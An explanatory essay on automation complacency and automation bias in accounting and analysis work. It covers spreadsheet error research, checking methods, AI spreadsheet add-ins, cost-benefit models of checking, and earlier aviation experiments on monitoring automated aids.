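# Automation complacency in professional work: unchecked AI output and the older record of spreadsheet error

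## What checking is for in accounting and analysis work

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so that its failures go unnoticed. Much of the early research on it concerned pilots and operators who monitor machines. It now concerns accountants and analysts too, because the spreadsheet programs they use every day include generative AI, software that produces text, formulas or whole workbooks from a written request. People made many spreadsheet errors long before that, and researchers have been counting them since the 1980s. Any claim about how AI affects the accuracy of professional work has to start from that older record and from the checks that firms already had.

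### The work and the usual checks

The most basic part of the work is bookkeeping, which means recording what an organisation earns, spends, owes and is owed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, counts about 1.6 million such jobs in 2024. The typical duties it lists include checking figures for accuracy and reconciling differences, as well as entering data. The Bureau expects the number of jobs to fall by 6% by 2034 as software takes over routine tasks, and the remaining clerks to spend less time on data entry and more on analysing the books.

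Accounting staff close the books once a month. DOKKA's *Month-End Close Checklist*, a software vendor's guide, describes the close as reviewing, reconciling and finalising the previous month's activity to produce accurate statements. Staff confirm that every transaction is in the records, add accruals (costs the firm has run up but not yet paid), and look into figures that have moved more than expected. They have little time to do all this. The Journal of Accountancy describes one company where an unwritten rule had barred vacation during the first seven days of the month.

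Analysts also build financial models, usually spreadsheets that turn assumptions about prices, volumes and costs into projections, and write up the results for clients or managers. A number can pass from the ledger (the firm's master record of transactions) to a model and then to a slide, and the person who acts on it may see only the slide.

Firms use four main kinds of check on this work. Self-review takes the least effort. The person who did the work rereads it, recalculates a few figures and considers whether the total looks reasonable. This catches slips well enough but is poor at catching misunderstandings, because the person still has the same misunderstanding when rereading.

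*The AQuA Book* (2025), by the UK's Government Analysis Function, sets out how British officials should assure the quality of analysis. It requires the analyst and the "assurer", who is formally responsible for checking, always to be separate people, even on quick and simple jobs. It also distinguishes verification, which checks that the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is right for its purpose. A reviewer can verify a model by recalculating every cell and still miss that it was built to answer the wrong question.

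Reconciliation compares the work with a record that someone else made. The standard case is the bank reconciliation, which Badgett (2024) explains for local governments in *The Bank Reconciliation*. Suppose the bank statement shows £50,000 and the ledger shows £47,020. A cheque for £3,000 has not yet cleared, so the clerk deducts it from the bank's figure. The bank has charged a £20 fee that nobody entered in the ledger, so the clerk deducts it from the ledger's figure. Both sides now show £47,000. If they still differed, the clerk would have to find out why, and a common reason is two digits in the wrong order. Badgett advises that someone who does not keep the records should do the reconciliation and that another person should sign it off. Much of the method's strength comes from using the bank's record, which is unaffected by the firm's bookkeeping mistakes.

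The last check is an audit by someone outside the company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 1000* (2024) requires an auditor to be independent of the company and to obtain "reasonable assurance" that its financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The standard describes this assurance as high but not absolute. The auditor must also exercise professional scepticism, which includes keeping a questioning mind and not settling for evidence that is less than persuasive. The auditor is looking only for misstatements that matter, alone or together, to people who rely on the statements.

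Nobody applies all four checks to every piece of work. The Government Analysis Function asks for checking in proportion to the risk and complexity of the analysis, with more checking when the method is new or a decision rests heavily on one model. It accepts that checking cannot remove all risk.

### A ten-line sales forecast

In an invented example, a small office-furniture supplier wants to forecast next year's sales. An analyst lists ten products with their prices and last year's unit sales, and puts the expected growth in unit sales, 5%, in a separate cell. The formula on each line multiplies units by price by 1.05.

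| Product | Units last year | Price | Forecast sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desks | 400 | £250 | £105,000 |
| Chairs | 1,000 | £120 | £126,000 |
| Lamps | 1,500 | £40 | £63,000 |
| Bookcases | 300 | £200 | £63,000 |
| Filing cabinets | 500 | £160 | £84,000 |
| Monitor stands | 2,000 | £30 | £63,000 |
| Whiteboards | 400 | £100 | £42,000 |
| Footrests | 1,000 | £20 | £21,000 |
| Screens | 200 | £150 | £31,500 |
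| Meeting tables | 50 | £600 | £31,500 |
| **Total** | | | **£630,000** |

The owner has decided to rent a second storage unit if the forecast passes £620,000. It does, so she signs the lease.

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, divides spreadsheet errors into mechanical, logic and omission errors, and all three could occur in this small sheet. Mechanical errors are slips. The analyst might type the price of a desk as £205 instead of £250, which lowers the total to £611,100. Or the formula for the total might stop at the ninth line and leave out the meeting tables, which lowers the total to £598,500. Either slip would lead the owner to turn down a lease she needs.

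A logic error is a wrong formula or method. Suppose the units came from the sales team's plan for next year, which already includes growth. The sheet then counts the 5% twice, and the right total is £600,000. An omission error is a needed item missing from the model. If customers send back 4% of what they buy and the sheet has no line for returns, the firm will keep £604,800 of its £630,000. In both cases the owner rents space she should not rent under her own rule. All of these errors are material, meaning large enough to change the decision of someone relying on the figures. A £5 mistake in the price of a footrest would take the forecast to £635,250 at most and would not change her decision.

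The checks differ in which of these errors they can catch. An analyst reviewing their own work would find the £205 with the price list open, but probably not without it, because £205 is a believable price for a desk. A colleague who clicks on the total will see that its range stops a line short, but a printout shows only a plausible number.

Reconciliation works better on this sheet. Without the growth factor, units times prices should equal last year's sales in the ledger. With the mistyped price, the sheet gives £582,000 against the ledger's £600,000, and with the short total it gives £570,000. If the units already include growth, the sheet gives £600,000 and the ledger about £571,000. Someone then has to explain the gap. Reconciliation can still miss the omitted returns, because if the bookkeeper records returns in a separate account, the sheet matches the ledger's gross sales. Somebody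 who knows the business has to notice the missing line, and Panko reports that people rarely detect omissions.

The 5% assumption is even harder to check, because there is no ledger for next year to reconcile it against. An auditor is also unlikely to look at it, since the audit covers the financial statements and not internal forecasts. The firm therefore relies on the analyst, and perhaps one colleague, to check the assumption on which the whole sheet depends.

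### The same forecast from an AI tool

Now the analyst opens an AI assistant in the same workbook and asks for the forecast. This is an ordinary use of such products. *Use Claude for Excel*, Anthropic's guide to its add-in for using Claude models in Microsoft Excel, lists "Build a 12-month revenue forecast using historical trends" as a sample request. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, can also edit the workbook directly. The analyst soon has ten lines, a total and perhaps a paragraph of commentary.

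Errors can enter at the same points as before. The difference is that the analyst who typed 5% knew where it came from, and the analyst who finds 5% in a cell does not. There is now a fair amount to establish:

- whether the units and prices match the firm's records, for the right year
- where the growth rate came from, and whether the units already include it
- whether every line uses the same formula and the total covers all ten
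- what the sheet lacks that someone who knows the firm would have put in, such as returns
- whether the commentary agrees with the numbers

AI output is in some ways easier to check than a colleague's work. According to Anthropic, its add-in highlights every cell it changes, adds explanatory comments and links to the cells an answer is based on. A tool that copies prices from a list also has fewer chances to make an error like the £205 one, though it can copy from the wrong list.

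The explanations need checking too. In *Using the Claude add-in for Excel*, Stirk (2026) describes trying the product for the ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants. In more complex workbooks he sometimes got circular references, which are formulas that depend on their own result. The tool sometimes failed to repair them when asked, and in a few cases it hallucinated, giving a fluent explanation that had no basis in fact. Asking for built-in error checks improved the result, but human review was still necessary. When a request didn't specify conventions or acceptable exceptions, the tool made its own assumptions. This was one person's trial, and newer AI models have since replaced the ones he used, so it helps identify the kinds of error to look for but is weak evidence of how often they occur.

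Vendors leave checking to the customer. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* tells users to review and verify anything Copilot creates before relying on it, and to avoid using Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance. Anthropic does not recommend its add-in for final client deliverables without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification.

Analysts who built a spreadsheet themselves would review it before a colleague reviewed it again. If an AI tool builds the spreadsheet, the analyst is already reviewing work they didn't do, so a manager could easily count that as the independent review and skip the colleague's, leaving one human check instead of two. The Government Analysis Function, by contrast, wants greater weight placed on having subject experts check the output of AI models, which it classes as "black boxes", meaning that users cannot readily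 see their internal workings. A generated spreadsheet is only partly a black box, because anyone can read its formulas but cannot see the reasons for choosing them.

### Complacency, bias and over-reliance

It is often sensible to check a reliable tool lightly, but checking less than the tool's record and the stakes justify is complacency. Suppose an analyst has used an AI assistant for forty forecasts and found nothing wrong. The forty-first arrives in the first week of the month, when the analyst still has accruals to finish, and the analyst glances at the total and sends the forecast on. The total leaves out every line after the ninth, which the analyst would have seen by clicking on the cell.

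Automation bias is using an automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on such outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In the forecast example, the biased analyst, unlike the complacent one, looks at the growth rate, and has also read an email from the largest customer, which plans to halve its orders. But the tool's 5% figure comes with a well-written justification, so the analyst keeps it without weighing the email against it.

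*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental studies, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. It found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they often do during a month-end close.

This leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the owner signs a lease because of a wrong total. A missed-alert error is failing to act because the automation raised no alarm, as when a cell marked "checks OK" stays green and nobody looks further. Automation researchers call this second kind an "omission error", which could be confused with leaving a line out of a spreadsheet.

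Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling or an attitude, and they also count handing a task to a system that should not have it. Someone may trust a tool very little and still accept its answer to save time. Researchers can count over-reliance because it is an action, but the count is an imperfect measure of complacency, since a complacent analyst accepts nothing wrong when the tool happens to be right, and a careful one can check thoroughly and still miss an error. A wrong figure in a finished report is therefore weak evidence of complacency until one knows how often people miss the same kind of error in work done without AI.

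Residual error is the error that remains after checking and reaches the client or owner. Its rate is the rate at which errors occur times the share that checkers miss. The error profile of a way of working describes how many errors it produces, what kinds they are, how easily people find them and how much harm they do. A hand-built forecast with three typing slips may be safer than an AI-generated one with a single bad assumption if a reconciliation exposes the slips but no check exposes the assumption.

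### Three questions that evidence can answer

Judging whether AI makes professional work less accurate requires knowing how often errors occur, how often someone catches them, and whether AI changes either rate. The fair comparison for an AI-built forecast is the forecast the same analyst would have built by hand, with the same deadline and reviewer.

Professional experience is a poor guide to error rates because, as Panko points out, people remember the errors they fixed and don't know how many remain. An accountant who has "never had a problem" with a tool or a spreadsheet may have encountered few errors, or may have missed the ones that were there.

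Other evidence has to fill the gap, and each kind has its limits. Theory can explain why people would check less and predict when, but it doesn't provide rates. In experiments, researchers can plant errors, known as seeded errors, so they know how many there are. They can also randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which is the cleanest way to isolate its effect. However, the tasks are usually short, and participants have less to lose than an accountant with a client. Field audits, in which experts inspect spreadsheets in real use, cover work with real consequences. But nobody knows the true number of errors in those files, so an audit counts only the errors the inspectors found.

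Tests of AI systems measure how often the output is wrong before any person has checked it, and they go out of date as new models appear. Firms' records cover real work at scale, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed, and firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways. Surveys record what people say about their checking, which may not match what they do. Reports of individual failures can show how a wrong figure got past each check, but they cannot give a failure rate because nobody counts the work that went out without errors.

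## Why people stop checking a tool that is usually right

An analyst may go through a new tool's first forecast line by line and only glance at the fortieth. Psychologists who study automation attribute the change mainly to how attention works and to the decline of unused skills. Another explanation is that people check only when it seems worth the effort, in which case the analyst may not be doing anything wrong. All of these explanations can be true of the same analyst, but they suggest different remedies.

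### Attention moves to the work that needs it

In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey set out a model that begins with a person's readiness to leave a tool unwatched, which they call complacency potential. The tool's record and the person's general attitude to technology both affect this readiness. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) developed a scale to measure the personal part of this readiness, which they describe as similar to trust but distinct from it.

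Competing tasks, such as month-end accruals, then draw an analyst's attention away from a tool they are already inclined to leave unchecked. The analyst may skip the formulas or open them without taking in much. Nothing happens unless the output is wrong, in which case the result is a commission error or a missed-alert error.

An analyst who notices a failure becomes less willing to leave the tool's output unchecked. After a run of correct outputs, the analyst becomes more willing, because not checking has saved time and caused no harm.

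A run of forty correct forecasts is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. If 2% of its forecasts contain a serious error, the chance that forty in a row are all correct is 0.98^40, or about 45%. If the analyst only glances at each forecast and catches one error in five, they will notice an error in 0.4% of forecasts, and the chance of noticing none in forty rises to about 85%. An analyst who checks less sees fewer errors, so the tool appears to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

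The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduced the basic complacency effect. It also reproduced the effects of task complexity, variable reliability and periodically returning control to the operator. This gives some support to the learning part of the explanation by suggesting that ordinary learning could be enough to produce complacency, although a simulation can match people's behaviour without working the way people do.

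Seeing a tool fail may also make people more careful only about that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some engineering students with an aid that twice failed to raise an alarm. Those students later looked harder for faults the aid might have missed, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly than the other students did. By analogy, an analyst who has once caught a wrong total might then check the totals but still accept the growth rates without checking them.

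### The monitoring job that automation leaves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about people who supervise industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could watch effectively for no more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same could happen when an accountant ticks off a review checklist at the end of a long day.

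Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. An operator who was once experienced may therefore be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

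A system is also harder to check when it does the job better than the person checking it. A firm installs the system because it is better, then asks the person to judge whether it is working properly. If the computer weighs too many factors too quickly for anyone to follow, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The half-hour limit matters less in accounting than in a control room, because a spreadsheet doesn't change while the analyst takes a break, and the analyst can recalculate a line later. The argument about skill applies more easily. An analyst who has built many forecasts by hand has probably learned to ask about returns and will ask when reading a generated sheet, while someone who has only reviewed generated sheets has had fewer chances to learn the question. But this effect would take years to appear, so an afternoon's experiment can't detect it.

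*Ironies of Automation* still describes automation well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three technology-dependent fields and concluded that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and a student. They found that checking AI output took subject knowledge and time, and that teachers who would accept AI marking wanted the model to have a rubric or marking criteria. In accounting, a ledger or a bank statement can serve as the standard, but a forecast of next year's growth can't be checked against either, so the reviewer has to rely more on their own knowledge.

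*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) examined 527 written accounts by researchers who had used AI to help write code. Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves. This is worrying if inexperienced people are also worse at finding errors. However, the two groups reported similar ways of checking, and the study did not measure how many errors either group found.

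### What a check is worth

The cost account needs no lapse of attention and no loss of skill. Checking takes time, and a person has a reason to check when

**chance of an error × chance of finding it × loss borne > cost of checking**

If finding an error avoids its whole cost, the average loss a check prevents is the chance of an error, times the chance of finding it, times its cost. Suppose a forecast has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, a reviewer would find that error 60% of the time, and the check takes $10 worth of the reviewer's time. A reviewer who would lose $500 if the error got out, perhaps through a smaller bonus, gains 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 from checking, which is less than $10, so the reviewer skips it. If the same error would cost the firm $5,000, the check is worth $60 to the firm, so the firm is better off if it is done.

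Neither the employee nor the firm has misjudged anything in this example. They agree on the error rate, the detection rate and the cost of the check, and they disagree only because they bear different losses. Telling the employee to be more careful would not change the $6 the employee expects to gain by checking. A cheaper check could change the employee's decision, since at $5 it would be worth doing.

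The rule also explains why people check a better tool less. With a 10% chance of error, the $10 check pays for itself when the loss from an error would be above about $167. With a 2% chance, the loss would have to be above about $833. When a tool improves from 10% to 2%, it is therefore sensible to stop checking work where an error would lose between about $167 and $833.

Economists have made a more general version of this argument. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) modelled people who can process only a limited amount of information and must plan for different situations. These people are unprepared for an event when it is unlikely and when the right response to it has little to do with the right response in normal times. A wrong formula in a usually correct workbook fits that description fairly well, because the normal response is to send the file on and the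 right response to an error is to stop and trace it.

People decide whether to check a tool based on how often they believe it errs. If light checking has led the firm's manager to believe that the tool errs in 0.4% of forecasts, when the true figure is 2%, the check on the $5,000 forecast seems to be worth $12 instead of $60. The check is then barely worth doing, and the manager would stop if its cost rose above $12.

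In a 2012 paper described in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones drew a related distinction between people who take a risk because they haven't perceived it and people who perceive it and find it tolerable. Better information would correct the manager's false belief in 0.4%, but the employee who stands to lose $500 has no false belief to correct. For that employee, the remedy has to change how much work checking takes or how much the employee stands to lose.

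Researchers' descriptions of how they checked AI-written code are consistent with the idea that people skip checks that take more effort. O'Brien and colleagues found that 53% mentioned running the code, which takes little effort, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. But tests and reviews were already uncommon in scientific programming, so these figures can't show that AI made them uncommon. The figures also come from what people chose to write about one episode, and some may have left out checks they did.

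### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of the idea that people skip checking because of the effort it takes. Across five experiments, 731 online workers had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

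The researchers varied the effort the task took by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. They varied the effort of checking by giving some participants an explanation that showed the AI's route through the maze. A wrong route always went through a wall, so participants could check the answer by following the route and looking for a crossing, without solving the maze.

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. On hard mazes, highlighting the route reduced over-reliance. It made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes, where it saved little work. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") takes more effort to follow than a highlighted one. It led to more over-reliance than highlighting did, with no detectable difference from giving no explanation.

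They also tried to make the errors as obvious as possible by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero in that condition. The result is promising, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate, because the condition had only 15 people and this part of the work was exploratory.

The researchers paid 114 participants either $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze to vary the benefit of being right. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. In the last experiment, 76 participants chose between bigger rewards without an explanation and smaller rewards with one. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 to have the highlighted route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. A hundred credits were worth at most ten cents.

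The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are good evidence that whether people check an AI depends on how much effort checking takes and what they gain from it. If the result applies to spreadsheets, links from a forecast to the cells behind it should help a reviewer more than a well-written paragraph of commentary. But the experiments differ from office work in several ways. Mazes have one right answer, the explanations exposed every error, and participants did not risk losing a client. The researchers say they do not know whether the findings extend to high stakes or to open-ended generative tasks. The AI was also wrong one time in five, and the results may not hold for one that is wrong one time in fifty. Participants got no feedback during the main task, to keep their view of the AI from changing, so the experiments don't test how a long run of correct outputs affects checking.

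People can respond to the effort a task takes without judging it correctly. Clarke and Hunt (2015) asked people either to prepare for two equally likely tasks or to concentrate on one. The best strategy was to prepare for both when the tasks were easy and to concentrate on one once they became hard enough. In experiments on target detection, throwing and memory, no participant switched at the right point, and most did not adjust to difficulty at all. The effort of checking is therefore a better guide to whether people will check more or less than to whether a given person will check the right amount.

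### Is skipping a check complacent?

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Nobody can watch everything, so each source of information has a best rate at which to check it, and a person who checks at that rate will still miss some failures. They argued that only someone who checks less often than that is complacent. They also warned, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

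Suppose an analyst receives fifty forecasts a month, each with a 2% chance of error. A check costs $10 and catches 60% of errors, so under the cost rule it is worth making only if an error would cost the firm more than $833. Ten of the forecasts meet that threshold, so the analyst should check those and leave the other forty. The fifty forecasts will contain an average of one error a month. Of that average, 0.8 will be in the unchecked forecasts, and the analyst will miss another 0.08 in the ten checked. An observer who counted only missed errors would see almost nine in ten go uncaught and call the analyst complacent, even though the analyst did what the firm should want.

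The example leaves out one benefit of checking, learning how often the tool is wrong. An analyst who never opens the forty low-value forecasts won't find out if an update raises the tool's error rate from 2% to 10%. The best rate of checking is therefore probably somewhat higher than the simple rule implies, with occasional checks even where little is at stake.

Few experiments have compared how much people check with how much they should check, given the time it takes. Bahner and colleagues measured students against a standard of complete verification. For each fault in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, the researchers listed the readings a person would need to verify an automated aid's diagnosis. The students looked at 60% of them on average. Those who later caught a false diagnosis had looked at 89%, and those who accepted it had looked at 49%. But the standard made no allowance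 for the time checking took, and the students had two other tasks to do, so the 60% average doesn't show that they checked too little.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for. It models how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation, and applies the model to data from earlier experiments. People who used consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's best strategy, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made their monitoring worse, so the paper concludes that the result doesn't fit complacency as the cause of their poor monitoring.

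The objection is right that a missed error proves little about the person who missed it, but that doesn't clear the employee who skips the $10 check, because how often it is best to check depends on whose losses count. The check is worth doing when $5,000 is at stake but not when only $500 is. If the stakes include everyone who relies on the figures, the employee is being complacent, even with a good private reason for skipping the check. Whoever set up the job so that a check worth $60 overall is worth only $6 to the person doing it is at least partly to blame.

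### How many errors remain

If *e* is the share of formulas that are wrong before checking, and *d* is the detection rate, the residual error rate is

***e* × (1 − *d*)**

Take a workbook with 100 formulas and compare building it by hand with generating it.

| Way of working | Wrong formulas before checking | Share found | Wrong formulas left |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.9 | 60% | 1.56 |
| With an AI tool | 2.0 | 20% | 1.60 |

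The tool makes about half as many errors, but people check its output less, so the finished workbook is very slightly worse. If errors occur independently, about four in five workbooks will contain at least one error under either way of working.

To match the 1.56 errors left in the hand-built workbook, the tool's user has to find 22% of the tool's 2.0 errors. That share would be 48% for a tool that gets 3% of formulas wrong, and zero for one that gets 1.56% wrong. Any tool with a lower error rate than that does better with no checking than the person does with checking. Checking its output would still remove errors, and the cost rule determines whether they are worth removing.

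The detection rate depends on how much someone checks and how well they check it. A reviewer who finds 60% of errors when checking, but checks only a third of the formulas, finds 20% overall. To reach the 22% detection rate, this reviewer would need to check about 37% of the formulas. Competing tasks and weak incentives mostly reduce how much gets checked, while the loss of skill that Bainbridge described reduces how many errors each check finds.

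The 2% error rate in the cost rule was the chance that a whole forecast was seriously wrong. Here, 2% is the share of formulas that are wrong, so a workbook with 100 independent formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. When a vendor or a study reports "98% accuracy", the figure could refer to either measure.

The 3.9% and 60% come from experiments in which people built or inspected spreadsheets. Multiplying them assumes that the errors people make while building are about as easy to find as those in the inspection experiments. The tool's 2% and 20%, the dollar amounts, and the 2% and 60% in the cost rule are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works, not estimates of how current AI tools or their users perform.

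Detection rates can also fall when nobody has become complacent. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of mechanical errors and 30% of logic errors. If 60% of the errors in hand-built workbooks are mechanical and the rest are logic errors, the reviewer finds 60% overall. Now suppose a tool makes few mechanical errors, so that they are only 10% of its total. The same reviewer, working just as hard, finds 35%. Researchers might attribute that drop to inattention when the cause was a different mix of errors.

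The calculation so far treats every error as equally harmful, and they seldom are. Accounting for severity means multiplying the number of remaining errors of each kind by their average harm, then adding up the results. A tool that gets 1% of formulas wrong and goes unchecked leaves one error per 100 formulas, against 1.56 in the hand-built workbook, but it still does more harm if its errors are on average more than 1.56 times as harmful. One wrong growth assumption that runs through a whole forecast could easily be that much worse than a typical error in the hand-built workbook. Conversely, a tool could leave more errors than an analyst and do less damage if its errors are mostly wrong labels and the analyst's are mostly wrong totals.

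## Experiments on monitoring automation before generative AI

The first experiments to measure automation complacency used simulated flying, with failures that the researchers had planted.

### Watching for failures while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered the aircraft and managed its fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants had to catch.

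For some participants, the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, so people apparently can stop watching even a poor tool, and consistent performance may be enough to make them do so.

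When participants had only the systems to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people had missed them because they were also steering and managing fuel, as the attention model predicts. That doesn't prove they were wrong to look away, since watching the systems more would have meant watching the steering less.

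Incidents on real flights fit this pattern. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research, describes an analysis of 143 incidents from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason.

### Following an aid that is wrong

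The 1993 experiment compared kinds of automation, while Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people miss more with an aid than without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called theirs the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were never wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another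 six.

| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

The 6.0 is what the unaided group's total implies, which makes sense because people without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow.

People with the aid missed 41% of the events on which it was silent, and people without it missed 3% of the same events. These are missed-alert errors. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, people followed it 65% of the time, which is a commission error, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% as the share of silent events that aided participants noticed, but the averages in the results work out at 59%.)

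The aided group still did better overall. It got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the events where the aid failed, a net gain of 5 in 100. But the aid increased the total harm if an error on one of the 12 failures did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event.

People followed the aid and missed the failures even though they didn't think it was perfect. On average they guessed that it was right about 81% or 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time on each measure.

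In Skitka's results, the correlations show that people who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, although the accompanying text describes the opposite relationship. The correlations don't establish cause. Suspicion may have made people check, or checking may have shown them more of the aid's mistakes. People who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task also made more errors, especially commission errors.

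A follow-up experiment with 144 students was closer to the office practice of having a second person check the work. Half the crews had one member and half had two, and both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. But the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and watched the same screen at the same time as the pilot. A colleague who reviews a spreadsheet the next day, with nothing else to do, is a more independent check. Reviewers with their own deadlines may be in a similar position to the co-pilots.

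### Pilots, practice and the first failure

Students flying for course credit might be careless in ways that professionals are not. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, therefore tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computerised displays, on simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Aviation Today describes trials by the same research group in which the display showed a false message about an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

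So the pilots knew the right rule and didn't apply it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing cues that they had expected but that weren't there. This is a problem for anyone who tries to learn how carefully people check by asking them. A reviewer who honestly recalls tracing a total back to the ledger may be recalling what reviewers normally do.

Aviation Today reports a separate study in which 75% of crews with an automatic sensing system shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The magazine presents this result too as evidence that automation can lead pilots into error. Both groups were pilots, so a difference in experience between professionals and students can't explain the gap.

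Professionals don't always stick with a failing tool. In experiments by Riley, which Gawron reviews, people could choose whether to let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers while they did another task. Only 35% of students used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, and that share did not fall after the system failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout the failure. The students' low use shows that people often leave a tool alone when they have the choice. Skitka's participants, by contrast, could ignore the aid's announcements but couldn't avoid seeing them.

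Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron also describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues, who gave 40 students a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation and then two 40-minute simulator sessions. Students who scored high on complacency potential were worse at noticing the automation's failures. But they were also worse at manual steering, and complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The questionnaire may therefore have measured absent-mindedness as much as trust in machines.

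*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts are also prone to complacency and that simple practice doesn't cure it. This makes sense because people who practice with a tool that is usually right mostly see it being right, and get very little experience of catching its errors.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had participants diagnose faults in a simulated environmental control process. One group worked without help. The others had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials, to make them dependent on it. They diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort than the unaided group. Then the aid failed for the first time, giving some of them no advice and the rest wrong advice.

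Missing advice and wrong advice both reduced accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it far more. People whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, presumably because they noticed they had to do the work themselves. Wickens and colleagues attribute the harm from missing advice to complacency and the harm from wrong advice to automation bias. They note that earlier research on alarms similarly found that false alarms caused more trouble than misses. In diagnosis, wrong advice may do more harm partly because a plausible answer removes the reason to look for another one.

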